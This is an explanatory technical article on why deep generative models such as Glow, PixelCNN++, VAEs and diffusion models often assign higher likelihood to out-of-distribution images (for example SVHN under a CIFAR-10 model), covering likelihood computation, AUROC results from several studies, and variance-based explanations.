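# High likelihood for out-of-distribution data in deep generative models, and detection by gradients and scores

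## Generative models and the idea of detecting unfamiliar inputs by low likelihood

A deep generative model is a neural network that represents the probability distribution behind a dataset, such as a collection of photographs. Once trained, it can produce new examples, and most kinds can also assign any input a likelihood, a number that is large where the learned distribution is dense. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. The natural way to use a generative model for this task is to train it on familiar data and treat inputs with low likelihood as unfamiliar. This often fails for images because deep generative models can assign higher likelihood to a different dataset than to held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, a finding known as the likelihood paradox.

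Detecting unfamiliar inputs matters for safety when a model is deployed. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns every input to one of those ten. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, note that such networks are well known to put unfamiliar inputs into known classes with high confidence. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite an experiment by Louizos and Welling in which rotating a handwritten digit could make a network predict another class with high confidence. Some methods let a classifier flag unfamiliar inputs, but they need labels or examples of the unfamiliar data, and the inputs that matter most in practice may be ones nobody thought to collect. A generative model needs only unlabelled in-distribution data, meaning data from the same source as the training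 set.

### Bishop's threshold rule

The idea is older than deep learning. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, dealt with an industrial problem: companies had trouble demonstrating that a trained network would go on giving reliable outputs in routine use, and novel inputs were an important potential source of errors. His test case was the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, describe his decision rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood:

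$$\text{reject } x \quad \text{if} \quad \log p_\theta(x) < \tau .$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ is the model's parameters (the network's weights), $p_\theta(x)$ is the density the model assigns to $x$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The reasoning, according to Nalisnick and colleagues, is that a classifier probably had too few training examples in a low-density region to make a reliable decision there.

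One practical way to set $\tau$ is to compute the log-likelihoods of held-out in-distribution data and take their 5th percentile. The rule then rejects about 5% of familiar inputs, and setting it doesn't require guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like. It rejects only inputs with low likelihood, so an input with an extraordinarily high likelihood always passes.

In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, published the same year, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) grew a mixture of Gaussian distributions to represent a system's "normal" states, put a threshold on it, and used it to find epileptic seizures in a medical record. According to Havtorn and colleagues, nobody considered failures to detect unfamiliar data a major issue for probabilistic models before deep generative models arrived.

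### Two gradients with the same name

The log-likelihood $\log p_\theta(x)$ depends on both the parameters $\theta$ and the input $x$, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Unfortunately, researchers call both gradients "the score".

The *parameter score*, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the input $x$ more likely. This is the older sense of "score", from classical statistics, and it underlies the score statistic that Bergamin and colleagues use for OOD detection. The *input score*, $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)$, is the direction in which to change the input to make it more likely under a fixed model. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) uses the word in this second sense, as does most writing on diffusion models.

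A bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 shows how the input score differs from the parameter score. At $x = 3$ the input score is $-3$, because moving the input down towards the mean raises its density. The parameter score with respect to the mean is $+3$, because moving the mean up towards the input also raises the density. The two scores differ only in sign here, but in a deep model they also differ in their number of entries. For a small colour image, the input score has 3,072 entries, one per pixel value, while the parameter score has one per network weight, often millions.

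Papers on detection also use "score" more loosely, with "OOD score" meaning any number that ranks inputs by how likely they seem to be out-of-distribution. "Detection statistic" is the safer term for such a number.

### Density, probability and training

A density is not a probability. A uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.1 has density 10 everywhere on it, and no probability can be 10. To get a probability one has to integrate the density over a region $\Omega$:

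$$P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p_\theta(x)\,dx .$$

A high density at one image therefore does not determine how much probability lies around it. The density also depends on the units of the pixel values. Dividing all pixel values by 256 raises the density by a factor of 256 for each dimension of the image. This rescaling affects all inputs equally and does not change their ranking, but anyone comparing densities between papers has to correct for it.

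Digital images bring a further complication. Each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a model that works with densities can exploit this by placing ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. As Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain, the likelihood can then become arbitrarily high, even on test data. The usual remedy is dequantisation. One adds to each pixel value a random number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the data fill the gaps between the integers. If $q$ is the model's density and $Q(x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole unit cube above the integer image $x$, Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average) yields

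$$\int_{[0,1]^D} \log q(x+u)\,du \;\le\; \log \int_{[0,1]^D} q(x+u)\,du \;=\; \log Q(x),$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. The left side is what one measures on noisy data. The right side is an honest log-probability and can never exceed zero, so, as *Flow++* (2019) spells out, the spikes no longer pay. Dequantisation remained standard practice a decade later, according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025).

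Training by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the training data as likely as possible. This is the same as bringing the model close to the unknown true distribution $p^*$, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_n) \;-\; \mathbb{H}[p^*].$$

The entropy $\mathbb{H}[p^*]$ does not depend on $\theta$, so lowering the divergence amounts to raising the average log-likelihood of the $N$ training examples.

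This objective contains no term for inputs that $p^*$ does not produce. When the training set consists of animals and vehicles, the sum does not include the density at a picture of a house number. That density is constrained only by the requirement that the total probability equal one. Theis and colleagues fit a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians, and maximum likelihood avoids giving any data point a tiny probability but puts a lot of probability where there are no data. At the other extreme, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, point out that a sufficiently flexible model without any restraint would converge on spikes at the training examples and give zero density to everything else, including the test set. How a real model behaves away from its training data thus depends heavily on its architecture and how it generalises.

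### Bits per dimension

Log-likelihoods of whole images are large and unwieldy numbers, so most papers divide by the number of pixel values and switch to base 2. *Variational Polya Tree* (2025) gives the plain form, with the sign turned round:

$$\mathrm{bpd}(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p_\theta(x).$$

A lower value means the input is more likely. When the pixels have been rescaled, adding a constant undoes the change of units. This constant is the "offset" in the version that *StAD* (2026) uses for diffusion models. For pixels divided by 256, it is 8.

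The unit, bits per dimension, comes from data compression. The negative base-2 logarithm of an image's probability is the number of bits that an ideal lossless code built from the model would use to store it. A raw 8-bit image takes 8 bits per dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $D = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ dimensions, so it takes 24,576 bits raw. A model that reaches 3.35 bits per dimension would reduce this to about 10,300.

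Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to very large likelihood ratios. For an image with 3072 dimensions, a gap of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits in total, so one image is nearly two billion times as likely as the other. A gap of one bit per dimension is a factor of $2^{3072}$.

Theis and colleagues show that you can't judge a model's likelihoods by how its samples look. Mixing an excellent model with white noise, so that 99% of the samples are noise, lowers the log-likelihood of any image by at most $\log 100$, or 6.6 bits. For a 32 by 32 colour image, that is only 0.002 bits per dimension. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces perfect samples but has very low likelihood on new images.

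### How each kind of model obtains its likelihood

**PixelCNN++**, which Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, introduced, is an autoregressive model: it goes through the image in a fixed order and predicts each value from those before it. The likelihood is the product of all the predictions,

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything earlier in the order. The network conditions on the whole pixels above and to the left, then predicts the red value of the next pixel, the green value given the red, and the blue value given both. For each it outputs a mixture of a few smooth bell-shaped (logistic) curves over colour intensity. The probability of the value 128 is the area under the mixture between 127.5 and 128.5. For 0 and 255 the area extends to infinity on the outer side, so no probability leaks outside the valid range.

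PixelCNN++ therefore produces true probabilities and does not need dequantisation. Salimans and colleagues measured 2.92 bits per dimension for their model on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and a worse 3.11 for the same model with added uniform noise and a continuous likelihood.

**Glow** is a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that turns an image $x$ into a latent vector $z$ of the same dimension. The latent vector has a simple fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, compute the log-likelihood exactly with the change-of-variables formula:

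$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\left|\det \frac{dh_i}{dh_{i-1}}\right|, \qquad h_0 = x,\; h_K = z .$$

The first part, the latent term, is the log-density of the point that the model maps the image to. The sum, the volume term, measures how much each of the $K$ steps stretches or squeezes space around the image. It is needed because probability must stay constant while volumes change. For example, the one-dimensional map $z = 2x$ doubles the width of an interval, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $z$.

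Glow avoids computing determinants of large matrices, which is slow. Its coupling layers split the input into halves $x_a$ and $x_b$, leave $x_b$ unchanged, and replace $x_a$ with $s \odot x_a + t$, an elementwise scaling and shift, where a neural network computes $s$ and $t$ from $x_b$. The log-determinant of a coupling layer is then the sum of $\log|s|$. Each step of the flow also scales the channels and mixes them at every position with an invertible $1\times1$ convolution. These two operations contribute the same amount to the volume term for every image, so only the coupling layers make that term differ between inputs. Glow reached 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

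**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs), which go back to Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, also have a latent vector $z$, but no invertible map connects it to the image. A decoder network defines $p_\theta(x\mid z)$, the distribution of images for a given $z$. The exact likelihood would be an integral over all possible $z$, which nobody can compute for realistic models. A second network, the encoder $q_\phi(z\mid x)$, proposes latent vectors that plausibly produced $x$, and this gives the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

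$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. The KL term penalizes latent vectors that are unusual under the prior $p(z)$.

A hierarchical VAE stacks several latent layers $z_1,\dots,z_L$, with $z_1$ next to the image and $z_L$ at the top. Each layer sets the distribution of the one below it. For an encoder that works from the bottom up, the form that Havtorn and colleagues analyse, the bound becomes

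$$\log p_\theta(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\left[\log p_\theta(x\mid z_1) + \sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\log\frac{p_\theta(z_i\mid z_{i+1})}{q_\phi(z_i\mid z_{i-1})} + \log\frac{p_\theta(z_L)}{q_\phi(z_L\mid z_{L-1})}\right],$$

with $z_0 = x$. It's the same trade between reconstruction and charge, except that each layer now has a charge of its own.

The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior, $p_\theta(z\mid x)$, and it varies from image to image. A low bound can therefore mean that the model gives the image low density or that the encoder approximates the posterior poorly for that image. A detector that uses only the bound can't separate these two cases.

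**Diffusion models** learn to undo noise. A fixed process adds Gaussian noise to the data little by little until only noise remains, and a network $s_\theta(x,t)$ learns the input score of the noisy data at every noise level $t$. Running the process backwards with this network turns noise into images. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, distinguish two likelihoods that come out of the same network. If the backward process is random, only a lower bound is available, much like the ELBO. There is also a deterministic process with the same distribution at every noise level, the probability-flow equation

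$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v_\theta(x,t) = f(x,t) - \tfrac12 g(t)^2 s_\theta(x,t),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the known drift and noise strength of the forward process. (The distributions match exactly when the network has the correct input score.) This is a normalizing flow in continuous time. One follows the image $x(0)$ along it until it becomes a noise vector $x(T)$, and adds up the change of volume on the way:

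$$\log p_\theta(x(0)) = \log \pi(x(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(x(t),t)\,dt ,$$

with $\pi$ the Gaussian noise distribution. The structure is Glow's, a latent term plus a volume term. With it diffusion models reached 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 in 2020 and 2.83 in 2021.

The "exact" likelihood is approximate in practice. A computer solves the equation in finite steps, and implementations commonly estimate the divergence $\nabla\cdot v_\theta$ from random probes because computing it in full is slow. *StAD* replaces the probes with a small distilled network that needs about a quarter of the evaluations. On CIFAR-10, its average likelihood differs from the probe method's by about 0.02 bits per dimension, with some variation between individual images. That difference is harmless for a benchmark average, but the variation could matter more for a detector, which ranks single images.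 Dequantisation is another source of error. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* points out that training uses Gaussian noise around each image while evaluation uses uniform noise, and that this mismatch worsens the measured likelihood.

### The datasets

Nearly all the experiments use small images from a few public datasets. Each model accepts only one image size, so researchers pair datasets whose images are the same size or resize one dataset's images to match the other's.

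- **MNIST**: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- **FashionMNIST**: clothes, shoes and bags in the same format as MNIST.
- **CIFAR-10**: colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels.
- **CIFAR-100**: the same format and style, with a hundred other classes.
- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers): colour crops of digits on buildings, 32 by 32 pixels.
- **CelebA**: photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers shrink for these comparisons.
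- **GTSRB** (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark): photographs of road signs, likewise resized.
- **ImageNet32**: the ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, as *On Designing Diffusion Autoencoders for Efficient Generation and Representation Learning* (2025) describes them.

Some pairs of datasets are much harder to tell apart than others. CIFAR-100 is *near-OOD* for a model of CIFAR-10 because its images show different objects but are the same sort of snapshot at the same resolution. SVHN is *far-OOD*, and a person can tell its images from CIFAR-10's at a glance. There is no sharp boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

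### Measuring a detector: AUROC

Bishop's rule needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold determines the balance between missed detections and false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector correctly flags against the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags, across all thresholds. The area under this curve, AUROC, summarizes it in one number, which equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more anomalous than a randomly chosen in-distribution one.

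Suppose the detection statistic is bits per dimension, where higher is more suspicious. Three in-distribution images score 3.1, 3.4 and 3.6, and two OOD images score 3.3 and 4.0. The AUROC is the fraction of the six pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image in which the OOD image scores higher. The OOD image at 3.3 scores higher than one in-distribution image, and the one at 4.0 scores higher than all three, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A perfect detector would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so low likelihood, low log-likelihood and high bits per dimension all give the same AUROC on images of one size.

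If the two OOD images get 2.2 and 2.5 instead, they lose every comparison and the AUROC is 0. Although the statistic separates the two groups perfectly, Bishop's rule rejects every familiar image before it rejects any OOD image. Reversing the rule would fix this case, but whoever sets up the detector would have to know beforehand whether unfamiliar data will get higher or lower values than familiar data.

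## Which unfamiliar data receive higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues tested Bishop's rule on the deep models of 2018, expecting a well-calibrated model to assign higher density to its training data than to some other dataset. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images. They also trained a second Glow on FashionMNIST and used MNIST as the unfamiliar data. Their Glow was smaller than the original because it had to fit on a single graphics processor, but it performed almost as well on CIFAR-10 (3.46 bits per dimension, compared with 3.35 for the original), so a weak model is unlikely to explain their results.

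| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images from the same dataset | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both rows, the unfamiliar images have the lowest value and therefore the highest likelihood, above even the training set. Histograms of the individual log-likelihoods show the whole SVHN distribution shifted upwards, so a few outliers can't explain the higher average.

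Over a whole image, the gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images comes to

$$(3.464 - 2.389) \times 3{,}072 \approx 3{,}302 \text{ bits}, \qquad 2^{3302} \approx 10^{994}.$$

The geometric mean density of the house-number images is about $10^{994}$ times that of the held-out CIFAR-10 photographs. The means are geometric because bits per dimension average the logarithm of the density. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, a gap of 1.125 bits per dimension over 784 pixels comes to 882 bits, a factor of about $10^{265}$. CIFAR-10's own training and test images differ by only 0.078 bits per dimension, or 240 bits.

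Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow on SVHN, and it reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN's test images. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles, was 0.33 bits per dimension worse on SVHN's house numbers. Training on SVHN helps, but the gain is less than a third of the difference between the CIFAR-10 model's results on the two datasets.

### Other pairs and other models

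Nalisnick and colleagues found more pairs of datasets in which the unfamiliar one gets the higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CelebA's faces assigns higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet assigns much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. Models trained on SVHN assign lower likelihood to CIFAR-10, and models trained on MNIST assign lower likelihood to FashionMNIST. Bishop's rule works as intended in these cases, so testing it only on models of digits would not reveal the problem.

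RealNVP, an earlier flow with the same kind of coupling layers as Glow, showed the same reversal. A PixelCNN and a convolutional VAE also showed it, both on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and on FashionMNIST against MNIST. These models obtain their likelihoods in quite different ways, and the VAE gives only a bound, so the cause can't lie in one model's formula. Within Glow, the latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but a much higher volume term outweighed this difference. A Glow with the same volume term for every image also shows the reversal, so the volume term can't be the whole cause.

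### Ensembles, early stopping and blank images

Nalisnick and colleagues checked whether overtraining caused the reversal by tracking bits per dimension during training. The curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 never crossed, so stopping early would not have prevented the reversal.

They also trained five Glows from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, because ensembles of classifiers are less prone to overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The gap stayed nearly the same. Averaging the likelihoods had little chance of closing a gap of 3,300 bits that all five models shared. The mean of five densities is at least a fifth of the largest one, so the ensemble's log-likelihood for an image is within $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, of its highest member's.

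Disagreement between the ensemble members is more informative. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, also trained five Glows on CIFAR-10, but scored each input by its average log-likelihood minus the variance across the five models. The AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.075 for a single model to 1.00. For VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, with MNIST as the unfamiliar data, it rose only from 0.423 to 0.766. The success puzzled Choi and colleagues, because in a toy example with Gaussians their statistic failed in the same way as the likelihood.

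The extreme cases are constant images and random noise. Earlier work on generative models had noted that constant images often get the highest likelihood, and Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed it. A uniformly grey image takes 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 Glow, and a black one takes 0.339 under the FashionMNIST Glow. Random noise takes 15.773 and 8.686 bits per dimension under the same two models, more than the 8 bits of an uncompressed file. A rule that rejects low-likelihood inputs therefore catches this kind of noise easily but accepts constant images.

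### Three other reports from 2018

Between September and December 2018, three other groups reported the same failure or signs of it. In the first and least specific report, *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) compared about a dozen detection methods, including a threshold on PixelCNN++'s log-likelihood. They chose each threshold with the help of one unfamiliar dataset and measured accuracy on another, in 308 combinations per method. PixelCNN++ had "a surprisingly low accuracy", in some settings worse than guessing. A simple autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs badly, was more accurate on every dataset. Shafaei and colleagues suspected that the network's likelihood estimates are only reliable near the training data. That would explain why the values are erratic far from that data, but not why they would be systematically high.

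Choi and colleagues independently found the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal in Glow, but some of the other pairs they tested do not reverse. The likelihood of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 separates ImageNet32 from CIFAR-10 fairly well (AUROC 0.938). It performs close to chance on CIFAR-10 images turned upside down (0.506), which people easily distinguish from upright ones. On a table of credit-card transactions, the likelihood of a single VAE worked well.

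The widest set of unfamiliar data for one model comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood per pixel as the detection statistic. The AUROC for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, was 0.158, so SVHN images usually received higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. A threshold that caught 95% of the SVHN images would also flag 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, the AUROC was 0.524, barely better than chance. Photographs of surfaces (0.694) and scenes (0.748 for Places365, 0.764 for LSUN) generally received lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but with far too much overlap for a usable detector.

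With PixelCNN++, detection was perfect (1.00) for Gaussian noise but only 0.442 for noise in which every value is one of two extremes. Perhaps this is because PixelCNN++ adds the probability in the tails of its distributions to the end values 0 and 255, which raises their likelihood.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models had largely replaced flows and VAEs for generating images by the time Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, tested one for the reversal. The full likelihood bound of their model needs 1,000 passes through the network, about a minute per image with the gradients they wanted. They used a single term of it instead:

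$$\ell(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1 \sim q(x_1 \mid x_0)}\big[\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid x_1)\big].$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image and $x_1$ is the same image after the first and smallest addition of noise. The term measures how well the model recovers $x_0$ from $x_1$, and estimating it takes only one noisy copy and one pass through the model. Dauncey and colleagues acknowledge that the term is very different from the full log-likelihood, but it still reproduced the paradox.

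A more complete calculation removes most of the doubt about the shortcut. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) computed the density of diffusion models by change of variables. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.064, almost the same as the 0.063 of the paper's normalizing flow. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, it was 0.240, a weaker reversal than the flow's 0.073.

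Dauncey and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a Glow on each of four datasets and evaluated every model on all four. The choice of training set had surprisingly little effect on the order in which the likelihood ranked the datasets, and SVHN ranked above CIFAR-10 whichever set the model had learned. This makes sense of the one-way pattern. If the ranking is roughly fixed, with SVHN above CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 above ImageNet, a pair reverses whenever the unfamiliar dataset ranks above the training set. A model trained on SVHN looks like a good detector because SVHN was at the top already. The ranking also fits the results for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which reverse when ImageNet is the training set and not when CIFAR-10 is. (Within a single dataset, too, some kinds of image consistently rank above others.)

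This ranking is only rough. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, usually gets higher likelihood than the training data under Kamkari and colleagues' flow trained on FashionMNIST (0.085), but not under their diffusion model (0.952). CelebA gets lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 in Choi and colleagues' Glow but higher likelihood in both of Kamkari and colleagues' models. This may be because Kamkari and colleagues used a simplified, cropped version of CelebA. Dauncey and colleagues warn that even the algorithm for resizing images can change detection results considerably.

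### Images the model does not generate

High likelihood for SVHN is strange because a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 produces samples that resemble CIFAR-10. If it sometimes produced house numbers, the explanation could simply be that it had learned too broad a distribution. The mismatch is starkest for the grey image, whose density is about $10^{2659}$ times that of a typical test photograph, even though the model's samples are not grey rectangles.

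Kamkari and colleagues computed the likelihood of generated images. They found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gives notably lower likelihood to its own samples than to MNIST digits, and they found similar cases among colour images, for both flows and diffusion models. A poor fit between the model and the data could explain low likelihood for real FashionMNIST images, but not for the samples, because they come from the model's own distribution.

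Kamkari and colleagues write that the models "never" generate such images, but inspecting samples can only show that they are very rare, since nobody would notice an event with a probability of one in a billion. Even that rarity is puzzling. Images can have high density and still be rare among samples, but an explanation of the paradox has to account for both.

### Models without the reversal

Not all density models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to SVHN, the best-known example of this failure. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) trained masked autoregressive flows, which rescale and shift each pixel value by amounts computed from the values before it. These flows use dense networks, without the convolutions of Glow and PixelCNN++. Both the flows and a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 1.0.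 The Gaussian's average log-likelihood was about 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and −199,300 for SVHN. This gap is so large that an independent replication would be useful.

The results on FashionMNIST against MNIST are weaker. The Gaussian reached an AUROC of 0.865 and a small masked flow 0.918, but a larger masked flow reached only 0.735, and a block neural autoregressive flow, which is more flexible still, only 0.5. Across these three flows, the average log-likelihood on the test images rose from 613 to 1,749 to 1,906 as the AUROC fell. Just and Ghosal conclude that the reversal is largely confined to models with convolutions and coupling layers. Architecture clearly matters, but on this pair the advantage of avoiding those layers shrank as the flows fitted the images better.

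The table lists the pairs for the more common models. The numbers are AUROCs for Bishop's rule, where 0 means a complete reversal. Rows without numbers are based on histograms from Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Flow, Kamkari and colleagues | Diffusion, Kamkari and colleagues | Glow or VAE, Choi and colleagues | PixelCNN++, Hendrycks and colleagues | Reversal |
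|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.158 | yes |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.423 | – | yes |
| CelebA | SVHN | – | – | – | – | yes |
| ImageNet | SVHN | – | – | – | – | yes, strong |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | – | – | – | – | yes, modest |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 | 0.568 | – | varies |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 | 0.756 | – | varies |
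| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | – | – | – | 0.524 | near chance |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | – | – | – | 0.748 | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | – | – | 0.938 | – | no |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 | – | – | no |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 | – | – | no |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | – | no |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.796 | 1.000 | 0.979 | – | no |

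## Variance and entropy as explanations

Datasets rank in much the same order of likelihood whichever one the model was trained on, so a property of the images probably determines much of the ranking. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that this property is the variance of the pixel values. SVHN's pixel values vary less around their average than CIFAR-10's, and a model whose density peaks near the average image would assign SVHN higher likelihoods for that reason alone.

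### Expanding the log-density around a shared mean

Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ that of the unfamiliar data. The likelihoods reverse on average when

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)] > 0 .$$

This is hard to analyse for a deep network, so Nalisnick and colleagues replace the log-density with its second-order Taylor expansion around a point $x_0$:

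$$\log p_\theta(x) \approx \log p_\theta(x_0) + g^\top (x-x_0) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\{H\,(x-x_0)(x-x_0)^\top\}.$$

Here $g$ is the input score at $x_0$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-density curves. Taking the expectation under each distribution and subtracting removes the constant:

$$g^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_q[x]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x]\big) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}.$$

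If both datasets have the same mean and $x_0$ is that mean, the first term vanishes and the two $\Sigma$ are ordinary covariance matrices. This leaves half the trace of the product of the curvature and the difference in covariance. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so data that cluster more tightly around the peak get a higher average log-density.

This already assumes that the means agree and that the expansion holds as far out as the images lie. The means of SVHN and CIFAR-10 do roughly agree, differing by less than 38 brightness levels out of 255 in every dimension. But based on the variances below, a typical CIFAR-10 image is about a quarter as far from the mean image as an all-black image is from an all-white one, which is a long way for a local approximation. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call this approximation crude.

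### Constant-volume Glow

The curvature of an ordinary Glow is still too complicated to write down, so they turned to a simpler model. Constant-volume Glow keeps the $1\times1$ convolutions, but its coupling layers only shift half of the input, $x_a + t(x_b)$, and never scale it. The volume term is then the same for every image and contributes no curvature. With a Gaussian latent density of variance $\sigma_\psi^2$, the log-density is $-\|f(x)\|^2/(2\sigma_\psi^2)$ plus a constant, where $f$ maps images to latent vectors. Differentiating twice gives

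$$H = -\frac{1}{\sigma_\psi^2}\Big[J^\top J + \sum_d f_d(x_0)\,\nabla^2 f_d(x_0)\Big],$$

with $J$ the matrix of first derivatives of $f$ at $x_0$.

Two further simplifications follow. Nalisnick and colleagues count only the convolutions when they differentiate $f$, so the second derivatives disappear and each diagonal entry of $J^\top J$ becomes a squared product of convolution weights, $\alpha_c^2$ for colour channel $c$. They also take both covariance matrices to be diagonal, which leaves only the variances of single pixel values:

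$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta] \approx -\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\sum_{c}\alpha_c^2\sum_{h,w}\big(\sigma^2_{q,h,w,c}-\sigma^2_{p^*,h,w,c}\big).$$

The inner sum runs over the 1,024 positions in the image. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the three channel sums are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Inserting them gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big) \ge 0 .$$

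The weights appear only as squares, so the result can't be negative whatever the model has learned. That would explain why separately trained Glows have nearly the same gap and why the gap persists throughout training. Nalisnick and colleagues extend the argument to any latent density that is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, so replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace or logistic density would not change the sign. They write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The argument also fits ImageNet's place below CIFAR-10 in the ranking, because ImageNet has higher variance.

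The simplifications are more doubtful than the expansion because both ignore the relations between pixels. The shift $t(x_b)$ is the output of a neural network that takes the other half of the image as input, so its derivatives are not zero. Diagonal covariances mean that neighbouring pixels vary independently, which is false for photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues also reduced the variance directly by greying the images, moving every pixel value towards 128. The likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose, so contrast does affect the likelihood. But greying also shrinks the covariances between pixels and lowers the entropy of the data, so the experiment can't isolate per-pixel variance as the cause.

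### Latent densities with several peaks

Just and Ghosal objected that equal means and smaller variances are weak evidence that two datasets overlap. A ball centered in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and can have a smaller variance in every dimension, but the two don't overlap. They found that a single hyperplane separates MNIST from FashionMNIST. To distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, they used a network with three hidden units and only the first 30 principal components as input. It correctly classified 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and 99.1% of the SVHN images.

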